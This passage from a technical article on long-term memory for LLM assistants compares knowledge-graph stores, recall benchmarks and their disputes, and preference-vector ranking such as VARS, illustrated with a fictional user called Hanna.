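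Mem0's graph also keeps the old diet after a language model judges it obsolete. Chhikara and colleagues describe a creation date for each entity, but no separate dates for when a fact was true and when the system recorded it. Nguyen and colleagues classify the design as a flat graph, with no layers above or below the facts.

Mem0's commercial service used the graph to supplement its notes. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of agent memory, tested the service with the graph option on. The service returned notes and triples as two separate lists, and the testers pasted both into the prompt, notes first. Neither the service nor the testers ranked the triples against the notes, so a vital triple could appear below thirty notes of little use.

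### Turning feedback into triples

Zep and Mem0 extract whatever a conversation contains. An earlier method, *Knowledge Graph Tuning* (Sun, Du and Chen, 2024), starts when the user tells the model that its answer was wrong for her. In the paper's example, a woman wants an assistant to order food for her vegetarian dog. The graph contains (Dog, Enjoy, Meat), which her feedback should change to (Dog, Enjoy, Vegetable).

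Call her question $q$ and the answer she wanted $a$. The language model reads both and proposes $K$ relations that could link the entity in the question (the dog) to the entity in the answer (vegetables). These give a set $H$ of $K$ personal triples. The method then edits the graph $G$ so as to raise the probability of the wanted answer, which has two factors for each triple $z$:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{z \in G} P(a \mid q, z)\, P(z \mid q)$$

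$P(z \mid q)$ is the probability that the model retrieves triple $z$ for this question, and $P(a \mid q, z)$ is the probability that it gives the wanted answer once it has $z$. The sum is awkward to optimise directly. A standard inequality puts a lower limit on its logarithm for any distribution over the triples, and the method uses the distribution that weights the $K$ personal triples equally. Raising that lower limit amounts to lowering this loss:

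$$L = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{z \in H} \log\big[P(a \mid q, z)\, P(z \mid q)\big]$$

A triple scores badly if the model always retrieves it but it doesn't lead to the right answer, or if it would answer the question but the model doesn't retrieve it.

The method computes both factors from the model's own probabilities. For retrieval, it uses a prompt to find out what information about the dog the model needs. The probability the model gives to the relation "Enjoy" becomes the raw score of every triple with that relation, and the method divides this score by the total score of all the dog's triples in the graph. Retrieval therefore depends on what else the graph contains, so editing the graph can change retrieval without changing the model's weights.

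To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose $K = 1$ and the model scores "Enjoy" at 0.6 and "Is" at 0.2. When given the vegetable triple, the model produces the wanted answer with probability 0.9.

| Edit | The dog's triples afterwards | $P(z \mid q)$ for the vegetable triple | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Enjoy Meat, Is Animal | 0 | infinite |
| Add the vegetable triple | Enjoy Meat, Is Animal, Enjoy Vegetable | 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43 | 0.95 |
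| Remove the meat triple | Is Animal, Enjoy Vegetable | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Remove the animal triple | Enjoy Vegetable | 1 | 0.11 |

The last edit gives the lowest loss for this question but worsens the answers to every other question about the dog. The algorithm therefore alternates between adding the personal triple that helps most and removing the old triple that helps least, and stops when the loss falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would stop while the animal triple is still in the graph.

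The experiments used $K = 5$, where the published formula fits less well with the aim of changing as little as possible. A triple that isn't in the graph has a retrieval probability of zero, so the loss stays infinite until all five have been added. Taken literally, the loop would remove up to four old triples before then.

Sun, Du and Chen give several reasons for not changing the model's weights. Training takes far more memory than answering because it has to compute how every weight affects the error, while their method only runs the model forwards. Changing weights to fix one answer can unpredictably make others worse. They also point out that the user can read a triple.

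The experiments date from 2024 and used GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, starting from a public graph of common-sense facts. The researchers entered false statements one at a time, treating each as something the user believes, and then tested the whole set. Llama 3 with the edited graph ranked the user's answer above its original one in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent after fine-tuning one layer and 34 per cent with no change. On reworded questions, it scored 87 per cent with the edited graph and 51 per cent after fine-tuning. The graph method needed 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 37 for fine-tuning, and took about 0.15 seconds per item, slightly longer than one of the methods that edit weights.

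The gap is large, but the graph had an easier task because the model could read the desired fact in its prompt. The methods that edit weights also got worse as edits accumulated. These results are decent evidence for keeping a growing collection of facts outside the model, but not much evidence about personalisation, because the test used false facts about the world and did not include users changing their minds.

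### Why the newest statement shouldn't always win

Knowledge Graph Tuning treats the latest feedback as true and deletes whatever conflicts with it. When two facts conflict, Zep also favours newer information in choosing which one to close, but it never deletes an edge. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict, and whether it is right to favour newer information depends on the kind. The correction in this table is invented because Hanna's six messages contain none.

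| Kind of conflict | Hanna's case | What the graph should do |
|---|---|---|
| A newer state replaces an older one | She moves from Leeds to Lisbon | End the old fact on the day of the move |
| The user corrects an error | On 5 October she writes that the hay fever was her neighbour's | Treat the old fact as never true |
| Both statements hold, in different contexts | Short answers in general, full detail for legal work | Keep both open, each with its condition |

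"Newest wins" handles the move well, but it fixes only the present when it handles the correction. If Zep stores "Hanna doesn't have hay fever" as a fact that holds from 5 October, it ends the old fact on that date, so the graph wrongly records that she had hay fever from March to October. The four dates could record the truth if Zep expired the old edge on 5 October and left it no period in which it held, but the published rule only sets an end date. Any conclusion the agent drew from the hay fever, such as a note to avoid garden terraces, would also need correcting.

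In the answer-length example, the rule also gets the user's current preferences wrong if the model judges that "full detail for legal work" contradicts "short answers", because Zep then closes the April preference. Zep stores a full sentence with each fact, so a capable model should see from "for legal work" that the two preferences are compatible. But the outcome still depends on a single judgement that the model makes when the message arrives.

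Part of the difficulty is that a triple has no place for a condition. A designer can put the condition in the object, as the table of Hanna's graph does, or make the preference a separate node, with one edge to "full detail" and another to "legal work". A search that starts from a question about her lease then reaches the preference through "legal work", while a search about the weather doesn't. When two preferences apply, the more specific one should take priority, even if it is older. If Hanna writes "keep it short" in November while chatting about films, questions about her lease should still get detailed answers.

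Some newer systems put off the decision. Nguyen and colleagues describe Kumiho, which never alters a stored version and only moves a tag that marks the current one, so a wrong update is easy to undo. In APEX-MEM, a retrieval agent resolves conflicting records when a question arrives. The agent can therefore take the question into account, but it has to repeat the work each time.

### Searching the graph for a restaurant

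On 10 October Hanna asks where she should have dinner on Saturday. The search has to find only the few facts that matter. *G-Long* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical graph search method.

First, the system embeds the request and picks the entities most similar to it, which it calls anchors. For a question about dinner these would be "fish" and "vegetarian". Next it expands, collecting every triple within a few steps of an anchor. It keeps the triples most similar to the request and scores those again:

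$$S = \beta_1 \cdot s + \beta_2 \cdot w + \beta_3 \cdot e^{-\lambda \Delta\tau}$$

Here $s$ is the triple's similarity to the request, $w$ is its importance, and $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the system last used it. *Generative Agents* uses the same three factors in its simulated village, but asks a large model to rate importance. G-Long instead has a small model summarise the triples from each session, and sets $w$ to the model's attention to each triple while writing, divided by the highest value in that session. The system then puts the top $K$ triples into the prompt.

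Expansion doesn't help with Hanna's graph yet, because every edge touches the node "Hanna". From "fish", the search reaches her in one step and everything else in two, so the results depend entirely on the scoring. In the table, the similarities and the importance value for Leeds are invented. The other importance values are all 1 because each of those triples is the only one, or the top one, from its session. The weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and $\lambda$ is 0.01 per day.

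| Triple | Similarity | Importance | Days since use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats fish | 0.60 | 1 | 38 | 0.70 |
| Vegetarian (until 2 September) | 0.55 | 1 | 220 | 0.55 |
| Lives in Lisbon | 0.25 | 1 | 117 | 0.41 |
| Full detail for legal work | 0.05 | 1 | 22 | 0.39 |
| Lives in Leeds (until 15 June) | 0.25 | 0.6 | 117 | 0.33 |
| Hay fever | 0.15 | 1 | 203 | 0.32 |
| Short answers | 0.10 | 1 | 184 | 0.29 |

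With a budget of three triples, the agent retrieves the right ones. If the prompt shows each fact with its dates, as Zep's does, the model can work out that Hanna gave up meat and fish in March, started eating fish again in September, and lives in Lisbon. It could then sensibly suggest a fish restaurant by the river.

Lisbon ranks only narrowly above her preference about legal work, though. If the weight on recency rises to 0.3 and the weight on similarity falls to 0.5, the legal preference overtakes Lisbon, and the agent retrieves what she eats but not where she lives. Her wish for short answers comes last under either setting, although it applies to every reply. A preference about style rarely resembles the request, so it belongs in the short profile that goes into every prompt and should not depend on search.

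*Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time during retrieval, even though it stores many dates. A search that doesn't filter by date can fill its limited results with the user's old addresses. For Hanna's dinner, the omission happens to help, because a filter limited to current facts would have hidden the only trace of her not eating meat.

The graph is useful when the relevant fact has little in common with the wording of the request. Suppose Hanna asks where to take her sister on Saturday. Her request doesn't mention nuts, but if the earlier merge succeeded, the search starts at Marta's node and finds (Marta, CANNOT_EAT, nuts) one step away. The scoring could still discard this fact, since a nut allergy isn't close in meaning to an evening out.

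To find more candidates, Zep combines a similarity search, a word search and a walk through neighbouring nodes, which can start from recently mentioned entities. It can then order the results in several ways. One merges the ranked lists by summing $1/(k + \text{rank})$ for each item across the lists, where the constant $k$ reduces the advantage of first place. Another ranks facts higher if the conversation mentions them often, and a third ranks them higher if they are close to a chosen node. The method that needs the most computation uses a model to score every candidate against the request.

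Nguyen and colleagues warn that widening a search without control brings in irrelevant facts and fills the prompt. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that searches of factual graphs often follow only certain kinds of relation. For a dinner request, these might be diets, allergies and addresses, but a person or a model has to list them first.

### Linking a persona to its evidence

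The nut allergy is easy to find because a single edge leads to it. Often the relevant fact has no obvious link to the request. In an example from *PGMem* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a user who had earlier mentioned a vocal cord injury asked how to become a professional singer. Several other memory systems advised regular practice. PGMem found the injury and suggested rest and music production classes.

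PGMem builds a hierarchy from evidence to persona. Raw exchanges form the bottom layer, with summaries of episodes above them. Next come states, which are things true of the user at the moment ("trying to cut caffeine"), and traits, which the system infers from many conversations. Two kinds of edge join these layers. Source edges record which lower node a higher one came from. Evidence edges record whether one node supports, contradicts or has replaced another. They can also be labelled "irrelevant", mainly to stop the system from judging the same pair twice.

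A search starts from the nodes that resemble the request and follows the evidence edges outwards. It drops a state if the search has also found its replacement. For every other node $v$ it counts the nodes $S$ whose paths lead to $v$ as support and the nodes $C$ whose paths lead to it as contradiction:

$$\text{val}(v) = \frac{|S| + \alpha}{|S| + |C| + 2\alpha}$$

The constant $\alpha$ keeps small counts from producing extreme scores. With $\alpha = 1$, a preference with three supporters and no opponents scores 0.8. Adding one opponent lowers the score to 0.67. A preference with no evidence scores 0.5. The final ranking gives half its weight to this score and half to similarity to the request.

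This improves on "newest wins", because a contradiction lowers a preference in the ranking without closing it. Hanna's preference for short answers would remain after her request about legal work, with a slightly worse score. But the method depends on correct labels. Two of the researchers checked 25 random edges of each type in graphs built by a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model made the most mistakes on edges that record a change in the user. Its labels were right 52 per cent of the time for replacement and 36 per cent for contradiction, compared with 80 per cent for support.

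Replacement and contradiction edges are rare, with about 125 and 49 per session against 5,260 for support, and each one changes a count by only one. Choi, Kim and colleagues found that removing either rare type lowered accuracy by about two points on their longest test of user profiles, so even poor labels seem to help a little. Larger models may label better, but when the researchers moved to models with 4 billion parameters, a system of linked notes called A-MEM beat theirs on the same test.

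### Keeping events whole and kinds of memory apart

Triples also split events into separate facts. Suppose Hanna and Marta eat at a restaurant in Lisbon, and Marta has a reaction to the almond cake. The graph might record that Hanna ate there, that Marta ate there, and that Marta reacted to almond cake. No triple records that the cake came from that restaurant, and a search may return one of these triples without the others.

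In a hypergraph, one edge can join any number of nodes. *HyperMem* (Yue, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses these hyperedges to connect all the facts from one episode, and all the episodes on one topic. A language model decides when an episode has ended, based on whether the exchange seems complete, how long a gap follows, and whether the speakers change the subject. The system stores each episode's raw turns with a title and a summary, and each fact with the kinds of question it could answer.

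The search runs from the top down. It picks the ten best topics, then the ten best episodes within them, then thirty facts. Before any search, the system also shifts each node's embedding towards the average of the group it belongs to:

$$h'_v = h_v + \lambda \cdot \sum_{e \ni v} h_e$$

Here $h_v$ is the embedding of node $v$, and $h_e$ is a weighted average of the embeddings in hyperedge $e$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the embedding of the fact about almond cake moves part of the way towards that of the fact about the restaurant, so a question about either fact is more likely to retrieve both. Zep stores the same fact several times, between different pairs of entities, to get a similar effect.

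Other designs keep the graph small and leave the detail in text. A triple loses the wording of a message, including any hint that the user was joking or quoting someone. According to Nguyen and colleagues, LiCoMemory uses its graph mainly as an index and holds the content in session summaries and pieces of dialogue. H-Mem pairs a graph of entities with a tree that runs from dated events up to broader summaries, and links each entity to the fragments that mention it. MemWeaver keeps the source passages in a separate store, alongside its graph and a record of repeated patterns. These designs are harder to maintain, because a correction has to reach every store that contains the error.

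Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) call *HGP* a hybrid for a different reason, which is that it gives each kind of memory its own graph. They argue that a single pool of embeddings blurs the distinctions between events, facts, rules and the user's current situation. HGP stores events in one graph, lasting facts as triples in another, and rules in a tree of conditions and actions. A fourth graph tracks the current state of the conversation or task. A search queries all four at once.

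In one example, a user wants a painkiller. The graph of facts records an allergy to ibuprofen, the rule tree contains a warning to check the risk of bleeding when such drugs are combined with aspirin, and the graph of current states records that the user took aspirin that morning. A ranking by similarity alone could easily miss each of these.

HGP has to choose a graph for each message before storing it. Because it is meant for phones and other small devices, where calling a large model each time would be slow, a small classifier makes the choice. When the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold, a large model decides instead, and the system saves that decision as training data for the classifier. The threshold starts high and falls over time, so the classifier gradually takes over. HGP therefore trains the classifier on the user's own messages, but the language model that writes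 the replies stays the same. The risk is that the classifier misfiles a message. For example, if it stores Hanna's wish for full detail on legal work as an event in September, the rule tree won't contain that preference when she asks about her lease.

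## Does a graph recall more than a plain store of notes?

A graph takes more work to build than a list of notes, so it should find things that the list misses. Researchers usually check this with a recall test, in which they run a long history through the memory system, ask questions whose answers are in that history, and count the correct answers.

### Three tests of recall

Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, built LoCoMo by having language models play two people who stay in touch, each with a persona and a timeline of life events. Human annotators checked and edited the conversations, which average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens over up to 32 sessions. Like many later comparisons, *AMA* (2026) uses ten LoCoMo conversations and 1,540 questions. Of these questions, 841 need one fact, 282 combine several, 321 concern time,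 and 96 also require outside knowledge. Most comparisons, including *RecMem* (2026), leave out a fifth category, questions with false premises. Neither speaker in LoCoMo is an assistant, so the test doesn't closely match Hanna's situation.

LongMemEval, published by Wu and colleagues in 2024, comes closer. Each of its roughly 500 questions comes with its own history of dated chats between a user and an assistant. Histories in the smaller version, LongMemEval-S, run to about 115,000 tokens, according to *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026). Some questions concern facts that have changed, such as where Hanna lives now. Others have no answer in the history, and the agent should say so. The test also lists the sessions that contain the evidence, so researchers can measure retrieval separately from answering.

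HaluMem, which showed how many facts memory products fail to write down, also includes questions about its fictional users. In *Does Memory Need Graphs?*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) count 3.2 million tokens of dialogue in HaluMem's Medium version, or about 160,000 for each of its 20 users. The test doesn't list which sessions are relevant to each question.

Maharana and colleagues originally scored answers with F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so "the middle of June" would score badly against "15 June". Most later studies use a language model to mark each answer right or wrong.

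### Mem0 against Zep

The companies behind Zep and Mem0 both began by claiming the lead in their own papers. In January 2025 Rasmussen and colleagues reported that Zep beat MemGPT on an older recall test and also did well on LongMemEval. In April Chhikara and colleagues reported that Mem0's graph variant scored about 68 per cent on LoCoMo, slightly more than Mem0 without a graph, while Zep scored 66.

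Zep replied with a blog post, *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*. It reported a score of 75.1 per cent from its own run of the test and accused Mem0 of setting up Zep's product wrongly in three ways. According to Zep, Mem0 had given both speakers the role of user, although Zep's user graph expects one user and one assistant. Mem0 had also put the dates in the message text instead of the date field, and had run searches one after another, which made Zep look slow. Zep later corrected the post because it had first miscalculated its score. A competitor's page, Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, gives Zep's earlier claim as 84 per cent and mentions a rebuttal in which Mem0 accused Zep of misconfiguring Mem0's system. On its own site, Mem0 acknowledges an "active methodology dispute between the two teams".

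Zep's score was nine points higher when Zep set up its own system. That difference is larger than the gap between the two products in either company's results, so neither ranking means much. Each company also had a reason to set up its own system more carefully than its rival's.

In Mem0's own results on LoCoMo, a model that simply read the whole conversation scored about 73 per cent, higher than any version of Mem0. Zep pointed this out and argued that LoCoMo's conversations are too short to test memory. Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* argues on cost grounds that a system needing 26,000 tokens per question is not viable in production, however accurate it is.

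LoCoMo has other faults. Zep lists questions about images whose descriptions lack the answer, questions that name the wrong speaker, and one that asks when somebody went camping, though they camped in both July and August. Zep also found no questions about facts that change. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* found errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers, and found that the model judging the answers accepted up to 63 per cent of deliberately wrong ones. With a strict judge, a perfect system would therefore score about 93.6 per cent. By 2026 Mem0 was listing claimed scores of 94.7 per cent for Zep and 96.1 per cent for a product called ZeroMemory. If those runs used the same answer key, the judge must have accepted some answers that did not match it.

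Comparisons on LongMemEval have a different problem, because scores also depend on the model that answers the questions. Mem0 compares its own 94.4 per cent with 71.2 for Zep, but Zep's figure comes from its January 2025 paper and used GPT-4o. With the smaller GPT-4o mini and the same graph design, Zep scored 63.8, about seven points lower. Mem0 ran its test more than a year later, when newer models were available.

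HaluMem's results come from outside both companies. According to the figures Hu and colleagues reprint, Mem0 answered 53.0 per cent of questions correctly on HaluMem's Medium version, Mem0 with a graph 54.7 per cent and Zep 55.5 per cent. On the Long version, the figures were 28, 32 and 50 per cent. Zep's accuracy fell much less with the longer histories, but Zep differs from Mem0 in so many ways that the graph may not be the reason. Comparing Mem0 with and without a graph is fairer, and there the graph added about two points on Medium and four on Long.

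### Changing only the store

Hu and colleagues built a pipeline in which they could change the store and keep everything else the same. In the flat version, a language model writes a summary, a list of facts and some keywords for each session, and the system turns all three into one embedding. The graph versions either link such entries to each other or extract entities and relations. The researchers ran the comparison with two sets of models, all from 2024. In the weaker set, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters handled both extraction and answering. In the stronger set, GPT-4o mini handled extraction and GPT-4o answered.

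They first used the weaker set to measure what share of the relevant sessions appeared in the top five results. LongMemEval-M asks the same kinds of question as LongMemEval-S, but about much longer histories.

| Store | LongMemEval-S | LongMemEval-M |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, one entry per session | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| The same entries, linked by similarity | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Triples, searched by entity name | 0.91 | 0.66 |
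| Entities with written descriptions | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Linking similar entries made retrieval worse. The search starts from the entries closest to the question and then adds their neighbours, but an entry that resembles a relevant one isn't necessarily relevant itself. If Hanna asks where to eat, the search might start from the note about fish and add one about an aquarium she visited. Each such neighbour can take a place in the top five from a relevant entry.

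Triples alone do better on S, but searching by entity name works poorly. In one example, a user asked what they had cooked for a friend a couple of days ago. Searching by name returned entities such as "recipe ideas" and "couple of days", while searching by description found "last weekend" because its description mentioned a chocolate cake for a friend's birthday party. The system revises these descriptions as it merges entities, so one entry can gather what the user has said about a thing over many sessions.

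Following the graph's edges did not improve recall. When the system ranked sessions by their own similarity to the question, following edges one step out lowered recall in the top five from 0.95 to 0.86. With the best ranking, recall was 0.96 whether it followed edges or not. In the final comparison, the search matched the question to entity descriptions and retrieved the sessions associated with them, without following any edges. The system that beat the flat store therefore worked more like a well-written index of the people, places and things in the user's life than like a network that the agent explores.

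The final comparison also varied whether the answering model could read the full text of the five best sessions or only the 20 best extracted entries. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test and models | Whole sessions: flat | Whole sessions: graph | Entries only: flat | Entries only: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, stronger models | 76.0 | 89.2 | 75.2 | 69.0 |
| S, weaker models | 61.4 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 51.8 |
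| M, stronger models | 63.8 | 75.4 | 62.0 | 59.2 |
| M, weaker models | 52.6 | 54.8 | 47.8 | 42.8 |

The graph scored higher than the flat store in every row where the model read whole sessions, and lower in every row where it read only the entries. Hu and colleagues attribute this reversal to how much an entry contains. On LongMemEval-S the flat store averages about 270 tokens per entry, and the graph no more than 23 per entity. Twenty entries therefore give the model some 5,400 tokens from the flat store but under 500 from the graph. In one case where the graph failed, a user asked how much a painting of a sunset was worth compared with what they had paid for it. The graph returned the fact that a "flea market find" was worth triple the price, but its short entries didn't identify the find as the painting. The flat entries came with session summaries, which allowed the model to make the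 connection.

So a graph can help find the right conversation, but the model may do worse if it reads the graph instead of the conversation itself. This favours designs such as Zep, which keeps the raw messages as well as the graph, provided the agent shows those messages to the model.

The 13-point lead in the first row may overstate the graph's advantage, though. The graph's recall in the top five was 0.97 and the flat store's was 0.93, a small difference to produce such a large one in the answers. Searching the raw session text as well raised the flat store's recall to 0.95 but didn't improve its answers. Something besides retrieval probably contributed to the lead, and the paper doesn't identify it. The paper also lists GPT-4o mini as the answering model in its appendix but GPT-4o in its main results. On the longer test, the graph's lead in recall (10 points) was closer to its lead in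 answers (12 points).

### Weak extraction and the question of updating

On HaluMem the models answered from the extracted entries alone. With the weaker models, the graph gave correct answers to 49 per cent of questions and the flat store to 59 per cent. With the stronger models, the graph was ahead by 63 per cent to 56. The extraction step explains much of this. Llama's graph captured only 47 per cent of the facts it should have stored, while its flat notes captured 81 per cent. The gap was smaller with GPT-4o mini, at 65 against 78 per cent. Writing entities, relations and descriptions is harder than writing notes, and a small model does it badly. The test may also favour notes a little, since its list of expected facts consists of plain statements.

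Even on HaluMem, whether the graph does better depends on which flat store it is compared with. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues test a flat store that keeps every note separate and only adds new ones. With the same stronger models, it answered 66 per cent of the questions correctly, three points more than the graph.

That result complicates Hu and colleagues' advice on updating notes. They compared only adding notes with also letting the model revise an existing note or skip a new one, this time using the weaker models and the merged flat store. They did not test deletion. Updating raised the share of facts captured from 73 to about 81 per cent but lowered the accuracy of the notes from 94 to about 88 per cent. It helped on balance, and in one arrangement correct answers rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They conclude that updating is worthwhile, which seems to contradict Mem0's decision to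 stop doing it.

The two results may be compatible. Updating helped when each session's notes shared an embedding, whereas the best add-only result came from separate notes and a stronger model. The paper has no run that combines updating with separate notes and the stronger models, so it offers no direct comparison. Even GPT-4o mini made only 27 per cent of the updates correctly. With updates this unreliable, there is a fair case for leaving notes unchanged and resolving contradictions when a question arrives.

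### What the graph costs

Building a graph takes extra model calls to extract entities and relations and to merge descriptions. On LongMemEval-S, Hu and colleagues needed 1,181 minutes to build the graphs and 156 to build the flat stores. On LongMemEval-M, the graphs took 1,781 minutes and the flat stores 452, or about 2.1 and 0.5 seconds per session. Searching took about 45 milliseconds for both on LongMemEval-S, but on LongMemEval-M it took 574 milliseconds for the graphs and 240 for the flat stores.

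Hu and colleagues consider this manageable because the system can build the graph after a session ends, so the user never waits for it. That's fair for most purposes, but if Hanna mentions her new address and opens a new chat a few seconds later, the graph may not include the address yet.

The larger drawback is that the graph depends on the extraction model, and whatever that model leaves out is hard to find later. To save calls, the pipeline first asks a model whether a message is worth processing, and it builds the graph only from what the user wrote. As a result, the system did worse on questions about the assistant's earlier replies. If Hanna asked for the name of the restaurant the assistant had recommended in October, the graph might well not contain it. The larger model made this worse because it filtered messages more strictly. Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar view in their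 survey, that the benefits come from how a system builds, updates and queries its graph rather than from merely having one.

### A graph beside the episodes

A graph can be used alongside other records. In *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household robot a graph of the user's profile and kept its full episodic records.

Their test has two stages. In the first, the user gives complete instructions and explains their meaning, for example that a certain cup and dish on the living-room table are "my dinner setup". In the second, the user asks only for the dinner setup, and the robot has to recall the rest. Before adding the graph, they measured how well models performed with the episodes alone. GPT-4o completed 95 per cent of the tasks in the first stage and 85 per cent in the second, but only 64 per cent when a request combined two earlier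 episodes and 22 per cent when it combined three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 94 per cent to 64 and then 33. Four students who saw the same retrieved records completed all 20 of the tasks they tried.

Models handled single objects, such as a favourite cup, fairly well, but handled routines badly. On a sample of 30 tasks, shortening the episodes to their essentials made no difference to GPT-4o and cut the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 63 to 43 per cent. The episodes evidently record what the user likes and also serve as worked examples of how to carry out a task, which a summary removes.

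The profile graph is therefore stored alongside the episodes. It has the user at the top, kinds of knowledge in the middle, and objects, places and steps at the bottom, with edges that record the order of steps. Adding it raised success rates on single and combined requests for all four models that Kwon and colleagues tested, with the largest gains on routines. This is decent evidence for storing preferences separately from events, but weaker evidence for using a graph, because they did not test a plain written profile with the same content, which might have done as well.

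In a small check with reworded instructions, the system recognised known preferences every time, but in 5 of 20 cases it created a duplicate node for an object or place already in the graph. For example, it treated "mouse mat" and "mouse pad" as separate objects.

### Questions that need organised notes

LoCoMo and LongMemEval mostly test whether a system can find the right passage, and simple methods do that well. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) introduced EMem, which breaks the history into short statements and searches those. It outscored more elaborate memory systems on both tests. Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, therefore wrote questions that a person would answer by keeping organised notes. Their test, StructMemEval, covers family trees and company hierarchies, situations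 that change, shared expenses, and tastes inferred from many remarks about films and books. The main set has 51 scenarios of at least 250 messages each. All systems below used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the scores are percentages.

| System | Changing situations | Trees | Expenses | Tastes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| EMem | 29 | 57 | 0 | 14 | 25 |
| EMem with a graph | 36 | 55 | 0 | 14 | 26 |
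| Mem0 | 29 | 72 | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 0 | 72 | 0 | 17 | 22 |
| Text files the model edits itself | 84 | 98 | 16 | 37 | 59 |

Adding a graph raised EMem's score by one point and lowered Mem0's by eight. It didn't help Mem0 even on family trees, which are already graphs. The best system by far keeps ordinary text files and lets the model decide what goes in each one. The ranking was different on shorter scenarios, where plain retrieval did well until the relevant messages no longer all fit in its results. For a user with as little history as Hanna, searching the messages would probably be enough.

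The questions about changing situations show what "organised" means. In one scenario, a user with neighbours in Bali moves to Montreal and asks who their neighbours are. Without guidance, the agent updated the user's address but left "neighbour" in the file of each person from Bali, and counted all of them. With a hint to group neighbours by city, it answered correctly after updating only the address. Zep's rule for closing facts might well fail in the same way, because a new address in Lisbon doesn't contradict the statement that somebody is Hanna's neighbour.

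Newer models did not reliably do better. With the text files, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 50 per cent, GPT-5.5 35 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 27 per cent, but these are single runs on 10 to 15 problems per category, so the order could easily change. Nearly all the agents did badly on the expense problems, mostly because over hundreds of messages a model eventually skips a payment, enters one twice or makes one up, as when one agent recorded a sandwich that nobody had bought.

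Hints about how to arrange the notes helped more than switching from Mem0 to the text files. Shutova and colleagues conclude that models can often follow a good structure when given one but don't adopt one unprompted. A designer who already knows what users will ask about, such as diets, addresses and family relationships, could write a structure for it into the agent's instructions, which might help more than a graph database.

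## How can a user's preferences be held as a vector?

A preference vector stores Hanna's preferences as numbers, whereas notes, profiles and graphs store them in words. Neither Hanna nor the language model that writes her replies can interpret these numbers directly, so another component has to use them.

Some systems use the vector to re-rank the user's written notes, so it affects only which notes reach the prompt. Others turn it into a soft prompt, which the model receives along with the text. A related technique keeps the profile as text and adjusts the model's calculations as it writes the reply.

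| Use | What changes | Prepared once for everyone | Kept for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking notes | Which notes go into the prompt | The models that extract, embed and score notes | The notes and one or two vectors |
| Soft prompt | Extra vectors in front of the text | A network that turns a user's history into a soft prompt | A short code or memory vector |
| Adjustment while writing | The probability of each next word | A list of the model's components that matter for a group of similar users | A written profile and the group it falls into |

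### How VARS ranks notes

Hao and colleagues built VARS around short records called preference cards, each with a condition and an action. Hanna's message of 18 September might produce the condition "answering questions about legal work" and the action "give full detail". The card also holds a one-sentence version of the preference and an embedding of the message it came from. On held-out examples, the small model that extracts preferences caught 97.5 per cent of the real ones, but only 37.7 per cent of what it extracted was correct, so the ranking step has to keep many incorrect preferences out of the prompt.

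Some preferences apply to everything. VARS adds a card to every prompt, up to a limit of ten such cards, if its condition contains a word such as "always" or is very short and names no particular subject. Hanna's wish for short answers would probably qualify. Her preference about legal work has a more specific condition, so VARS adds that card only if a search retrieves it. A question about her lease could therefore put both cards in the prompt, and the model would have to recognise that the legal card is an exception to the general one.

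The search begins with the 64 conditional cards whose embeddings are closest to the request. A request to fix a bug doesn't look much like a note about code comments, so VARS also tries a version of the request that begins with a phrase such as "user preferences for coding". Next, a re-ranker, which is a model that reads the request together with one note, estimates the probability that the note is relevant. The logarithm of this probability is the card's base score $s_0$. VARS adds a bonus that depends on the user:

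$$s(m) = s_0(m) + z \cdot v_m, \qquad z = \beta_L z^{(L)} + \beta_S z^{(S)}$$

VARS computes $v_m$, the vector of card $m$, by subtracting the average of all card embeddings from the card's own embedding and keeping the 256 directions, out of 4,096, in which the embeddings differ most. The user's vector $z$ combines a long-term vector $z^{(L)}$, which carries over between sessions, with a short-term vector $z^{(S)}$, which starts at zero in every session. Their weights are $\beta_L = 2$ and $\beta_S = 5$. When $z$ and $v_m$ point in similar directions, their dot product $z \cdot v_m$ is positive, which moves the card up the ranking. The three highest-scoring cards go into the prompt.

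The bonus doesn't depend on the request. If the long-term vector raises the score of a card about contracts, it does so even when Hanna asks about dinner, and only the base score keeps the card out of the prompt.

### Learning from the user's next message

After each reply, VARS computes a reward $r$ from keywords in the user's next message. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" lower the reward by 1, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" raise it by up to 1. VARS shrinks the reward if the user has changed the subject, and keeps it between −1 and 1. Matching keywords needs no extra call to a language model, but it is crude. If Hanna asked whether the notice period in her lease was incorrect, VARS might well record a complaint.

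A real complaint may not be caused by the retrieved notes, because the language model may have not used a good note or got the answer wrong. A gate $g$ therefore sets how much of the reward counts towards retrieval.

| The user's next message | Best match between a retrieved note and the request | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear complaint | Poor (similarity below 0.2) | 0.9 |
| Clear complaint | Close (above 0.5) | 0.2 |
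| Clear approval | Fairly close (above 0.4) | 0.6 |
| Clear approval | Weaker | 0.3 |
| Anything else | Any | 0.5 |

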